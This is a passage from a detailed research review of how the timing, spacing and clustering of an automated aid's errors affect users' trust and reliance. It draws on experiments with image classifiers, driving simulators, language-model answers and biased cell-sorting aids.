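| Share of trust lost | 40% | 40% |
| Average trust over the 14 trials | 0.61 | 0.73 |
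| Final trust | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Correct labels needed to regain the earlier level | 4 | 13 |

Researchers who ask for one rating at the end would conclude that late errors do more harm. Those who average ratings from every trial would conclude that early errors do more harm, because the user spends most of the session recovering from them. Those who measure the percentage drop right after the error would find no difference between early and late errors.

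Without any error, trust would have ended at 0.89. The early error lowers final trust by only 0.06, because the 13 correct labels that follow restore most of what was lost, while the late error lowers it by 0.36. But trust right after the error is higher when the error comes late (0.52) than when it comes early (0.30). This matters for adoption, which may depend on how much trust remains and not on how much the user has just lost.

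### How trust changes from trial to trial

The rule assumes that trust falls faster than it grows. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) tested this in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* by having 75 participants rate their trust after each of 40 trials. Participants first looked at 150 pictures, then on each trial chose which of two pictures they had seen before. The procedure was sequential, and participants learned whether their final answer was right before rating their trust on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100. The aid was right on 70%, 80% or 90% of trials, and participants knew only that it was imperfect.

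| First answer | Aid | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A wrong recommendation lowered trust about three times as much as a right one raised it, so an aid would have to be right roughly three times for every error to keep trust steady. The size of each change didn't depend significantly on the aid's overall accuracy. The less accurate aids caused large drops more often, and trust after the last trial averaged 57 with the 70% accurate aid, 74 with the 80% accurate one and 82 with the 90% accurate one.

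Trust fell most when participants gave up a right answer because of the aid's wrong advice, and significantly less when they kept their right answer. An error may therefore reduce trust more if it comes after the user has become used to following the aid, because the user is then more likely to adopt the wrong label.

These changes are much smaller than those in the illustration. At a trust of 70, the rule would take away 28 points for one error, whereas participants lost 4 or 5. Gains of 5% and losses of 6% would be closer to what participants reported. With those figures and a starting trust of 0.70, one error in 14 trials leaves final trust at 0.82 and average trust at 0.75 if it comes first, and final trust at 0.80 and average trust at 0.79 if it comes last. The results are in the same order as in the illustration, but people's ratings vary so widely that a study would need about 500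 people per group to detect a three-point difference in final trust.

An error may surprise participants more after a long run of good performance than when errors come every few trials. In a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray, which Yang and colleagues describe, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant for 50 trials, and the researchers introduced pump faults on the 26th and the 40th. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

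### Trust ratings at the end of a session

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of early against late errors, in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*. They asked 364 people to imagine they were military operators looking for threats or moderators protecting children on social media. Each person saw 14 images, each with an AI label, and said whether they agreed with the label before seeing the right answer. For most participants, one label was a false alarm, which came on the first image, on the last or at a random point in between. The rest saw no errors. A separate group of 117 people had judged which false alarms would be severe.

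After the last image, participants filled in a questionnaire about their trust, scored from 1 to 5:

| | Error first | Error at random | Error last | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe error | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Minor error | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

The minor error had no visible effect in any position. The severe error lowered trust in every position, most of all when it came last. Participants who saw it first then saw 13 correct labels, which gave them a chance to change their minds. One moderator wrote that the aid "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool".

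In Freel and colleagues' study, a severe error probably did more harm at the end than at the start, but this is not certain. They list several significant comparisons with the late severe error, but none of these is with the early severe error. The difference between the two is 0.26 points. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from just below zero to about 0.5.

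Nobody in the "no error" column saw an error, so the labels "severe" and "minor" should make no difference there, yet the two groups differ by 0.14. This difference is presumably due to chance, and it makes the severe errors look more damaging compared with their own control group. When the researchers excluded the participants who saw no errors, severity and timing each still had a significant effect, but the evidence that severity changes the effect of timing was no longer significant (p = 0.08).

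It is also doubtful that timing matters only in military settings. Compared with seeing no error, a severe final error lowered trust by 0.85 points among the military operators and by 0.55 among the moderators. Only the drop among the operators was significant, but the effects of timing and severity did not differ significantly between the two settings.

These results concern rated trust, not adoption. The design could hardly have measured adoption after a final error, because no trials followed it. An experiment described in a student conference abstract published by the Berlin University Alliance measured both trust and the weight people gave to an AI's advice. Trust ratings were lower when the error came late, but timing did not significantly affect how strongly people followed the advice. The abstract suggests that many participants may not have noticed the errors.

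### Trust ratings just after the error

*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) measured trust much closer to the failure. Its 40 participants sat in a driving simulator and watched videos while a system steered the car. An automated car acts instead of offering an answer, but its driver, like the user of a decision aid, can accept what it does or step in. In the last of three 15-minute drives, the car twice swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds, near the beginning of the drive for half of the participants and near the end for the others. Eight times per drive, a voice asked them how much they trusted the system at that moment, from 1 to 7.

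Trust fell by 30.9% after an early failure and by 34.6% after a late one. The difference wasn't significant, but with 20 drivers in each group the study could easily have missed a real one. The figures are compatible with a late failure reducing trust by anywhere from 12 percentage points less to 19 points more than an early one.

The choice of measure also makes this result more likely. Ebinger and colleagues measured lost trust as a percentage because trust tends to rise during a drive, leaving more to lose later. Under the simple rule, the percentage loss is the same wherever the error comes, even though final and average trust differ. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the findings on final ratings, which measure the level of trust at the end rather than the percentage lost after an error.

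The early failure also came only after all the drivers had completed two drives. In the second, the car had drifted towards the lane markings four times in heavy rain. The researchers told the drivers that each drive used a different version of the system, but the drivers may still have carried over what they had learned.

In the early-failure group, trust was already rising ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and it recovered fully before the end of the drive. The drivers also watched the road more after the failure, then less once the car drove normally again. A late failure left less time to observe a recovery, so it is unclear from this study whether trust would have recovered as quickly.

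#### How long recovery takes

Recovery can be slower with a language model. *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations* (Martell, Baweja and Dreslin, 2025) reports a study in which 68 people read a model's answers to 20 trivia questions. The third answer was wrong. After each answer, participants rated its reliability and their overall trust in the model. Trust dropped immediately after the error and then recovered along a logarithmic curve, so going from one to two correct answers restored about as much trust as going from eight to sixteen. Ratings of the answers recovered far more quickly, so people could evidently accept that the latest answer was right while still trusting the model less because of the earlier mistake.

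The researchers tried three remedies: showing confidence scores, explaining what the system could do, and offering users some control and a way to give feedback. Trust recovered at the same rate with all three. Martell and colleagues warn that early errors may damage trust permanently, but 17 correct answers in one sitting are too few to show permanent damage, particularly as trust was still rising. Since the error always came third, the study also can't show that an early error is worse than a late one.

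It isn't clear why the drivers regained their trust in the car within minutes while these readers remained wary. One possible reason is that the drivers had already used the automation for half an hour, while the readers had seen only two correct answers. Another is that drivers can see when a swerve has ended, but readers can't tell from a false statement whether its cause is still present.

### Why earlier studies contradicted each other

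Differences in when trust was measured explain at least one older disagreement. Ebinger and colleagues discuss two earlier experiments, one that found late failures did more harm and one that found early failures did. The first used a questionnaire after the session, while the second added up the changes in trust that people reported during it. They argue that the second method was biased against early failures because it included the low ratings people gave while trust was recovering, and the session ended before people could give many such ratings after a late failure.

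The argument is sound if the aim is to measure how much damage one failure does. But if the aim is to measure how much a user trusted the aid during an actual shift, the low ratings after an early error should count, because an officer who is suspicious of the software for six hours works differently from one who becomes suspicious ten minutes before going home.

The effect of an error's position may also depend on its severity. Freel and colleagues describe a robot experiment by Luebbers and colleagues in which a failure at the end of a task lowered trust more than one at the start or in the middle, and another by Rossi and colleagues in which severe errors did more harm at the beginning. A severe error at the start may put some users off so much that they barely notice the good performance that follows. In the military version of Freel and colleagues' own task, some participants said that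 one early mistake had shown them what the aid was capable of, and that 13 correct labels didn't change their view.

The amount of experience after the error also matters, and most of these designs can't separate it from timing. In a session of 14 trials, an error on the first trial is followed by 13 correct labels and an error on the last by none. A researcher could separate the two by giving one group an error on trial 1 and another an error on trial 14, then showing each group 13 correct labels after its error before asking for trust ratings. If the ratings still differed, the difference would be due to the experience before the error.

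### From trust to adoption

Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *The Trust Recovery Journey*, measured both trust in an algorithm and reliance on its advice. Their 208 participants judged each of 14 legal cases before and after seeing the algorithm's advice. Trust fell significantly after both early and late errors and recovered quickly. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it recovered too. Kahr and colleagues conclude that people who have seen a system perform well become more tolerant of an occasional mistake.

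A drop that is significant in one group but not in the other doesn't by itself show that the groups differ. But the pattern is plausible, and the late-error hypothesis can still be right about trust ratings. In another experiment by Lee and Moray, from 1994, most operators used the automation when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves. If a user's confidence in their own judgement is 0.4 on the scale used in the illustration, an early error that lowers trust from 0.50 to 0.30 makes them stop following the aid until two more correct labels bring trust back above 0.4. A late error lowers trust by more, from 0.87 to 0.52, but the user keeps following the aid because trust is still above 0.4.

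Experimenters use this when they withhold errors at first. Fysh and Bindemann did so for two blocks in their third experiment, and Vicente and Matute did so for ten trials. Under the rule, ten correct labels would raise trust from 0.50 to 0.83 before the first error.

#### How well trust predicts the next decision

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, directly examined the link between trust after one trial and adoption of the AI's advice on the next. In their first study, 60 people each answered 30 science questions, and 20 doctors each diagnosed 30 fictional patients. This procedure was also sequential. For each problem, participants saw the AI's answer with a stated confidence, learned the correct answer, and then rated their trust from 0 to 10.

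When participants' first answer on the next case differed from the AI's, their chance of switching to the AI's answer correlated strongly with their trust rating (0.80 to 0.95 across the three versions of the task). Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

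The correlations are so high partly because of how the researchers calculated them. They averaged the switching rate across all decisions made at each level of trust, then correlated those averages with trust. If the chance of switching rose steadily from 30% at a trust of 0 to 60% at a trust of 10, the averages would lie on a straight line and the correlation would be 1. But if all levels of trust were equally common, the correlation between trust and individual decisions would be only about 0.2. Trust can therefore have a clear effect on the average switching rate and still be a poor predictor of a person's next decision.

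The pooled figures also mix differences between people with changes within a person. Some participants presumably both trusted the AI more and switched more than others throughout. That would produce a correlation even if nobody changed their behaviour after an error, so these results can't show how much adoption falls when an error lowers a particular user's trust.

If the doctors' rates applied to such a fall, the added mistakes with a very accurate aid would come mainly from too little trust. In the earlier example of an 80% accurate user and a 95% accurate aid, the aid was right in 190 of the 230 disagreements in 1,000 trials. Rejecting 68% of those correct answers instead of 40% would add about 53 mistakes, while accepting 26% of the wrong ones instead of 8% would add about 7. For such an aid, an early error may do most of its damage on later trials, when a wary user rejects correct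 labels.

Srinivasan and Thomason then tested whether an AI could compensate. When trust was below 5, it gave reasons for its answer, and when trust was above 8, it gave reasons why the answer might be wrong. The supporting reasons cut the rejection of correct answers by 13% to 31% when trust was low, and the counter-arguments cut the acceptance of wrong ones by 10% to 23% when trust was high. Giving the same explanations on every trial helped less and sometimes made decisions worse. A forced pause of ten seconds also reduced overreliance when trust was high. These methods depended on participants reporting their trust after every problem, which few officers or doctors would do in practice, and the researchers couldn't infer trust accurately enough from people's behaviour.

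### Errors close together or spread out

When an aid makes more than one error, spacing matters as well as position. The three-error aid described at the beginning could make its mistakes on trials 15, 30 and 45, or on trials 29, 30 and 31. Under the same illustrative rule, with trust starting at 0.5, the spread errors give an average trust of 0.76 over the 60 trials, and trust never falls below 0.5. With consecutive errors, average trust is slightly higher, at 0.79, but trust falls as low as 0.21. The average is higher because the second and third errors remove 40% of a trust level that is already reduced, and one long run of correct labels then restores the trust lost to all three.

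Real users may respond similarly. In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, a failure after a period of good performance lowered trust significantly, but a failure after other failures had little effect. When the system failed on every trial for a long stretch, trust began to rise again, perhaps because people had got used to the faults.

Spacing could also affect how many errors users catch. After the first error in a cluster, a wary user may look harder and catch the next two. When errors are 15 trials apart, trust may largely recover between them, so the user may check less carefully. This is only a prediction, but the comparison of two aids with six errors each, described earlier, would test it.

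#### An hour of watching for deer

*Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid* (Sanchez, 2006) provides the most detailed evidence on the spacing of errors. Its 120 participants, half aged 18 to 24 and half aged 65 to 75, drove a simulated farm vehicle for an hour. They had to keep a drifting square inside a box while an automated system warned them of deer. They could see ahead only while holding down the space bar, so each press was a check on the system. They saw immediately whether they had hit or avoided something.

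The hour contained 240 events of 15 seconds each. The system made 11 errors, for an accuracy of 95.4%. The first ten were either all false alarms or all misses, and the last was the other kind. The errors were spread throughout the hour for one group, fell in the first half for another, and fell in the second half for a third.

At the end, participants who had seen the system's errors in the second half trusted it less than either of the other groups did. This was one of the larger effects in the study, and it fits the late-error hypothesis. However, how recently the last error occurred can't fully explain the result, because the second-half and "throughout" groups both saw an error two minutes before the end, and the "throughout" group still trusted the system more. Either the number of recent errors mattered, or participants in the second-half group felt let down when errors began after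 half an hour of perfect performance.

The illustrative rule fails here because it would put final trust at about 0.8 in both groups. Under the rule, a few minutes of correct warnings remove most of the effect of earlier errors. People asked to rate a whole session seem to remember more of it than the rule implies.

Younger participants' trust ratings differed depending on whether the errors came in the first or second half, but their estimates of the system's accuracy were similar. Older participants gave lower trust ratings and lower accuracy estimates when the errors came late.

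Checking followed a different pattern from trust. Participants whose errors were spread throughout the hour looked at the view more often than those whose errors came in the first half. Sanchez says they also checked more than the second-half group, but his follow-up test was significant only for the comparison with the first-half group. The effect was small and varied with the kind of error. Still, it makes sense that people keep checking when errors keep appearing at irregular intervals, whereas the first-half group had a final 30 minutes in which each check confirmed that the system was right.

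Trust on the final questionnaire was lowest in the group with late errors, but the group with scattered errors checked the most, as recorded by key presses. Which distribution seemed to be the problem would therefore depend on the measure a researcher used. The distribution of errors had no significant effect on how many obstacles participants handled wrongly or on how well they kept the square in the box.

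An error-free start did seem to help participants learn more quickly, once errors began, which kind of error the system made. Those who experienced false alarms gradually learned to check the warnings, and those who experienced misses learned to check when the system gave no warning. Among the younger adults, when errors began early, the two groups took about half an hour to differ in how often they checked warnings. When errors began after 30 perfect minutes, the groups differed soon after the first few errors. Sanchez attributes this to familiarity with the system. By then participants had also practised the steering task for half an hour, which may have left them more attention for working out what was going wrong.

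### An aid that gradually improves or deteriorates

Errors can also become steadily rarer or more common. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) had people judge whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares, at a ratio of 51 to 49. People answered first alone and then with the aid's answer. For 40 people, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% over six blocks of 50 trials. For another 40, it fell from 100% to 50%. Both groups therefore saw the same number of errors, mostly early for the first group and mostly late for the second.

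Participants rated their trust every ten trials, and it didn't change significantly in either group. The late-error hypothesis would predict much lower trust at the end in the second group, whose aid had become no more accurate than a coin toss over the course of an hour, but the two groups didn't differ. An earlier experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues, with a similar design, found that trust declined whether the aid got better or worse.

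By contrast, adoption (the share of disagreements in which participants switched to the aid's answer) tended to rise as the aid improved and fall as it deteriorated. Neither trend was significant alone, but the difference between them was. Participants' final accuracy followed the aid's accuracy much more clearly than adoption did.

Holland and colleagues take this as evidence that people can depend more on an aid without trusting it more. The rise in final accuracy is weak support, because anyone who switches in a fixed share of disagreements will do better as the aid improves. The change in switching may also be a by-product of the aid's improvement. A person who is 70% accurate alone is wrong in 30% of their disagreements with an aid that is right half the time, but in 79% of their disagreements with one that is 90% accurate. If people are less sure of their wrong answers than of their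 right ones, they will switch more often with the better aid even if they don't notice that it has improved.

The researchers suspect that participants lacked the feedback they needed to judge their own performance. The numbers of blue and orange squares were nearly equal, so participants could seldom have been sure that the aid was wrong, and had little reason to trust it less when its errors became more common. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, participants learned after each trial whether their final answer was right, and therefore whether the aid had been right. Their trust changed with almost every recommendation.

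## Errors confined to one kind of item

In theory, errors that all fall on one recognisable kind of item should do less harm than the same number of scattered errors. Users can learn where the aid goes wrong, decide for themselves on those items and follow the aid on the rest.

Suppose two aids each make ten errors in 60 trials. One makes them all on a single kind of item, and the other makes them evenly across six kinds. A user who is 80% accurate alone on every kind can expect these scores:

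| Policy | Ten errors on one kind | Ten scattered errors |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt every label | 50 (83%) | 50 (83%) |
| Decide alone on one kind, adopt the label on the rest | 58 (97%) | 49.7 (83%) |
| Decide alone on every item | 48 (80%) | 48 (80%) |

A user who overrides the first aid on the right kind of item corrects about eight of ten wrong answers. Overriding the second aid on any one kind of item replaces labels that are right 83% of the time with judgements that are right 80% of the time.

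However, users may adopt some wrong labels before they spot the pattern, which lowers their score. A user who adopts k wrong labels and then decides alone on those items can expect a score of 58 − 0.8k. Anyone who copies the three-error aid described earlier scores 57, so the user of the ten-error aid does better only by spotting the pattern after at most one error. Someone sure enough to reverse the label on those items scores 60 − k, and still does better after two errors. A longer session gives users more trials in which to apply what they have learned. Over 600 trials with the same error rates, the user who decides alone could adopt 12 wrong labels first and still score higher than someone who copies the three-error aid.

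The argument assumes that users notice the errors, link them to a feature of the items, remember the link and act on it. It also assumes that users are more accurate than the aid on that kind of item. This condition is easy to meet when the aid is always wrong on those items, but not when it is wrong only some of the time.

### Sorting cells with a biased aid

The cell-sorting task in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* seems ideal for learning where the aid errs. All the aid's errors fell on images with 40% dark and 60% light cells, which people without an aid rarely misjudged. The third experiment had only 40 aided trials but still had ten wrong labels. It kept those images out of the first five trials instead of the first ten.

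| Errors on the 40/60 images | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (169 students) | 19% | 6% |
| Experiment 2 (199 people online) | 35% | 6% |
| Experiment 3, first half (197 people online) | 37% | 7% |

(The paper's text gives slightly higher figures for the first experiment, 22% and 7%.) Participants made almost no errors on the other images, with or without the aid.

Users therefore rejected between 63% and 81% of the wrong labels, which is far better than copying every label but worse than working without the aid. The error rates in Experiment 2 imply an overall accuracy of about 94% with the aid and 99% without it. An aid can hardly improve on 99%, so this comparison makes it look worse than it would on a harder task. If users were 80% accurate alone but rejected wrong labels at the same rate and adopted all the correct ones, the same aid would raise their accuracy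 to 94%.

The change over time is stronger evidence against the argument. In both experiments that measured it, participants made significantly more errors on the second five 40/60 images than on the first five. If they had been learning where the aid failed, they should have made fewer. Vicente and Matute suggest that participants either monitored the images less as they got used to the aid or got tired.

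The averages also combine participants who behaved very differently. In Experiment 2, the standard deviation of the aided group's error rate was 39 percentage points. It would have been about 15 points if every participant had the same 35% chance of following each wrong label. Many participants must have rejected nearly all the wrong labels, while others adopted nearly all of them. Those who rejected them may have learned the pattern, or may have been judging the cells for themselves from the start.

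Practicing without the aid did not visibly protect participants from its errors. Half of the participants in Experiment 3 did 40 trials alone before using the aid. They misjudged 7% of the 40/60 images when working alone and 37% with the aid, the same rate as participants who had started with the aid.

### Keeping the error after the aid has gone

In Experiment 2, participants then judged 25 more images with no aid. The group that had used it still got 18% of the 40/60 images wrong, compared with 5% for people who had never had it. In Experiment 3, those who started with the aid had an error rate of 37% while using it and 33% afterwards, which was not a significant fall.

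The aid also influenced how people classified new images. Some later images had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so neither answer was right. People who had used the aid put 58% of these in the category it had wrongly given to the 40/60 images, compared with 43% for people who hadn't. In Experiment 3, the figures were 74% and 53%.

Vicente and Matute consider two explanations. People may need time to return to careful judgement after relying on an aid, or they may have learned the aid's way of classifying the images. They argue that a slow return should have produced a steady decline in errors, and that it wouldn't easily explain the answers on the evenly mixed images. The second explanation seems more likely to me, but it complicates the argument from learnability.

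When an aid's errors follow a regular pattern, users can predict them, but they can also learn the wrong answers as correct. Scattered errors follow no rule that users could learn in this way.

The aid agreed with participants on every clear image and contradicted them only on one of the two hardest mixtures. Without feedback, they could reasonably but wrongly conclude that they had misjudged that mixture.

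Glickman and Sharot found a similar transfer in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2025). Participants watched moving dots and estimated what percentage moved from left to right. Working with a biased algorithm biased their judgements, while working with an accurate one improved them. Vicente and Matute also describe a case study by Kwong and colleagues, in which clinicians' decisions shifted unintentionally after repeated exposure to a model's predictions. It is less clear how long such effects last. In the cell-sorting experiments, the unaided trials followed immediately, so the results show only that the error persists for a few minutes.

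### Noticing the errors

In the 2023 experiments, 58% of the aided participants in Experiment 2 and 81% of those in Experiment 3 said they had noticed mistakes in the aid's advice, so failing to notice errors doesn't seem to be the main obstacle.

Three later experiments by Vicente and Matute tested whether warnings would help. Each had 60 aided trials followed by 25 unaided ones. In the first, 175 students read that 20% of the aid's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. In the second, 198 people were recruited online, and only some of them read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third repeated the second with 243 people and added a group that read the warning but never had an aid. In the last two experiments, the aid mislabelled the images with 60% dark cells instead of those with 40%.

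| Group | Errors on the mislabelled kind, with the aid | Errors on that kind afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 1, "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1, no information | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 2, warning | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 2, no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 3, warning | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3, warning but no aid | 4% (unaided) | 6% |

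(The figures for Experiment 2 are averages over participants whose aid made false positives and those whose aid made false negatives.)

Vicente and Matute recommend stating an aid's error rate instead of its accuracy. The results trend in that direction, but the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly. Only the "20% wrong" and no-information groups did, and only on the second five mislabelled images. In a separate analysis of the aided phase that accounted for which colour meant "positive", the overall effect of the information was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

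The evidence for the general warning is also mixed. The warning cut errors by about two fifths in Experiment 2, but by only three percentage points when the comparison was repeated in Experiment 3. Once the aid was off in Experiment 3, the unwarned group differed significantly from people who had never had an aid, but the warned group did not. However, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so it is uncertain whether the warning reduced the lasting effect.

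People could know roughly how often the aid erred and still follow it. The true error rate was 16.7%. In Experiment 1, the group with no information gave the most accurate average estimate, 22%, but also made the most errors. In Experiment 3, more than 80% of both aided groups said they had noticed errors, and they estimated the rate at about 20%.

However, Vicente and Matute did not report asking which images the aid got wrong, so a participant who answered "20%" may have thought the errors were scattered rather than confined to one kind of image. None of the warnings mentioned the pattern. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers tell users how an aid performs on particular subgroups of items. Users would then not have to discover such patterns themselves, but this works only for patterns the developers have found.

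### Linking the errors to a feature

#### A game with simple and complex patterns

An earlier experiment shows that people can find a pattern in an aid's errors when conditions favour it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had online workers inspect objects on a simulated assembly line with an aid that called each one defective or not. Workers could accept the label or press a button that supplied the right answer. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. The researchers had assigned the right answers at random, so workers couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves. They got feedback after every decision and could earn money only by learning when the aid was wrong.

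On average, workers came closer to the best possible policy as the game went on. One worker's aid mislabeled all small circles. She first learned to reject its labels on small red circles, but then accepted wrong labels on small blue ones. She stopped making most of her mistakes only after about 45 rounds. She had noticed the errors early, but took much longer to work out that they affected all small circles.

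Complexity made the aid's errors harder to learn. Workers earned more when the aid erred on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it erred on two, such as red squares and small circles. They also earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns.

The researchers then made the pattern less reliable. When the aid erred on only 85% or 70% of objects of the described kind and never on others, more workers chose correctly as the game went on. When it erred on 85% of that kind and 15% of all other objects, the share who chose correctly barely improved and stayed near 50%. A few errors outside the pattern may therefore be enough to keep users from noticing it.

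The payments could also explain the result. Accepting a label paid on average only if the aid was right more than 80% of the time. With a perfectly reliable pattern, workers earned 4 cents for each label they accepted outside the described kind. When the aid also erred on 15% of other objects, the average fell to 1 cent, so workers had much less to gain from learning the pattern. The conditions also differed in how many errors the aid made, so it is difficult to isolate the effect of the pattern.

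This was a generous test of learnability. Workers had feedback, a financial incentive and a button that was never wrong. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers in each condition to remove spam, which probably removed some honest workers who had failed to learn.

#### Blood vessels in mouse brains

*Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), which shares an author with the earlier study, reports much less learning in a real task. The participants were 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's research by judging whether blood in a vessel is flowing or stalled. After practice and a test without the aid, players judged 40 videos with the aid and feedback, then another 40 with the aid but no feedback. Half of the videos in each set showed stalls.

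All three versions of the aid were 75% accurate, making ten errors per 40 videos. One version made five errors on stalled vessels and five on flowing ones. Another made nine of its ten errors on stalled vessels, and the third made nine on flowing ones.

At the end, 72% of players disagreed or were unsure when asked whether they knew what types of errors the aid made. Thirty-three players who had used one of the two lopsided aids answered a question about the direction of its errors. Of these, 21 thought it erred equally on both kinds of video, nine chose the right direction, and three chose the wrong one. They had seen about 20 errors by then, half of them with feedback.

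Players still rejected wrong labels more often with one lopsided aid than with the other. Their unaided accuracy on the same kinds of video explains most of the difference:

| Errors per 40 videos | Wrong labels rejected | Accuracy expected without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 5 on flowing, 5 on stalled | 56% | 66% |
| 1 on flowing, 9 on stalled | 48% | 58% |
| 9 on flowing, 1 on stalled | 68% | 75% |

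The last column shows players' earlier unaided accuracy on flowing and stalled videos, weighted by the number of errors on each. Players were better at recognising flowing vessels, so they more easily rejected false reports of a stall. With every aid, they did 7 to 10 points worse on the mislabelled videos than their unaided accuracy would predict. They rejected an average of 58% of the wrong labels from the two lopsided aids, almost the same as from the balanced aid. Concentrating the errors on one kind of video seems to have given players little or no extra help.

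Inkpen and colleagues conclude instead that developers should adjust an aid to make up for its users' weaknesses. Players of middling skill improved from 70% to 80% with the aid that over-reported stalls, and less with the other two. But only eight such players used that aid, and across all 58 players the three versions did not differ significantly in how much they helped.

The pattern in this study was also less useful than the one in the cell-sorting task. Players could see only the aid's label, not whether a video belonged to the kind the aid got wrong, because that was what they had to judge. The aid that over-reported stalls gave 28 "stalled" labels per 40 videos, of which 19 were right. A player with average unaided accuracy would have judged about 18 of those 28 videos correctly, and so would have gained nothing by ignoring the "stalled" labels, even knowing that those were the ones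 to doubt.

### Remembering the link and acting on it

Once people have learned a pattern, they seem to act on it, at least when they have feedback and money at stake. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) changed the aid halfway through a 150-round version of the assembly-line game. The update raised its accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the new errors were a subset of the old ones, for example small blue squares instead of all blue squares. For others, the aid began to err on objects it had previously labelled correctly.

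The first kind of update improved workers' scores. The second lowered them below the scores of workers whose aid had stayed at 80%, because people had to learn a new pattern. This suggests that they had remembered the old pattern and were relying on it. The payments help explain the difference. A worker gives up 4 cents each time they avoid the aid on large blue squares after it has become reliable there, but loses 16 cents each time they trust it on a kind of item it now gets wrong.

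Real aids can change in the same way. The researchers trained pairs of classifiers to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, the first on 200 examples and the second on 5,000. The second was more accurate in every pair, but it was right on only 40% to 76% of the cases that the first had classified correctly. A doctor who has learned where an aid fails could therefore be worse off after an update that makes it more accurate.

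The cell-sorting participants had neither feedback nor payment for accuracy, and some followed the aid even though they knew it made mistakes. It is difficult to tell whether they failed to find the pattern in its errors or found it and didn't act on it. Asking them afterwards to pick out the images the aid had mislabelled would have helped distinguish these explanations.

### Patterned and scattered errors compared

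Bracamonte, Hidano and Kiyomoto (2022), in *Effect of Errors on the Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, compared patterned errors with random ones. Participants evaluated software that classified film reviews as positive or negative and highlighted the words that had influenced each decision. The errors were in these explanations, not in the classifications. The patterned version always treated "recommend" as a negative word, while the random version misread different words in different reviews.

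In one experiment, 277 people chose between two systems after seeing how each handled the same four reviews. System A was 87% accurate and System B was 89% accurate. Significantly fewer people chose System B when the errors in its explanations followed a pattern than when they were random. Many gave the highlighted words as their reason, so four examples were enough for these people to notice the errors and link them to a feature. In another experiment, 289 people evaluated System B alone and were less willing to recommend it when they saw the pattern. Patterned errors did not significantly lower trust ratings in either experiment.

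These participants used the pattern to judge the whole system. The argument from learnability requires users to follow the system on some reviews and overrule it on others, which these participants had no opportunity to do. Rejecting an aid altogether can reduce accuracy. A user who is 80% accurate alone and abandons the ten-error aid after spotting its pattern scores 48 out of 60. The same user would score 50 by copying every label and 58 by overruling the aid only where it fails. The researchers also chose the four reviews by hand, and a pattern would be harder to see among ordinary cases.

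The other experiments provide less direct comparisons. Bansal and colleagues compared reliable patterns with less reliable ones, but had no aid whose errors were entirely random. Inkpen and colleagues compared concentrated errors with evenly divided ones at the same accuracy, but their two kinds of item corresponded to the two possible answers. Vicente and Matute compared a biased aid with no aid, or with the same aid under different instructions. Their results show that people adopt many item-specific errors, but not whether people would have adopted more or fewer scattered ones.

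As recently as July 2026, the abstract of the conference paper *Navigating AI Errors* noted that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors. The cell-sorting task lacks a group whose aid makes ten scattered errors, some of them on the same 40/60 images, as in the design described earlier.

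## Errors on easy items and errors that people share

The images that the cell-sorting aid mislabelled were easy for people to label. Users are more likely to catch an error on an easy item because they can see the right answer. But they may also take it as proof that the aid is unreliable everywhere, and start rejecting its correct labels on items where they need help. Users usually miss an error on a hard item, so they lose little trust in the aid but accept the wrong label.

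For example, if passport software matches a 60-year-old man to a photograph of a young woman, the officer overrules it and may doubt it for the rest of the shift. If it matches a traveller to his cousin's photograph, the officer probably accepts the match and trusts the software as much as before.

### What people conclude from an easy error

The claim that errors on easy items undermine trust goes back to two experiments by Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006). Participants used an automated aid to search for targets. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the second, it either missed targets or gave false alarms, and it did so either on difficult trials only or on both easy and difficult ones.

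In both experiments, participants who had seen the aid err on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult trials than those who had seen it err only on difficult ones. They also became more willing to report a target and performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects. The problem was clearest in the first experiment, where participants doubted the aid on difficult trials even though all its misses had been on easy ones. Madhavan and colleagues suggest telling operators specifically where an aid fails, so they can compare its accuracy with their own.

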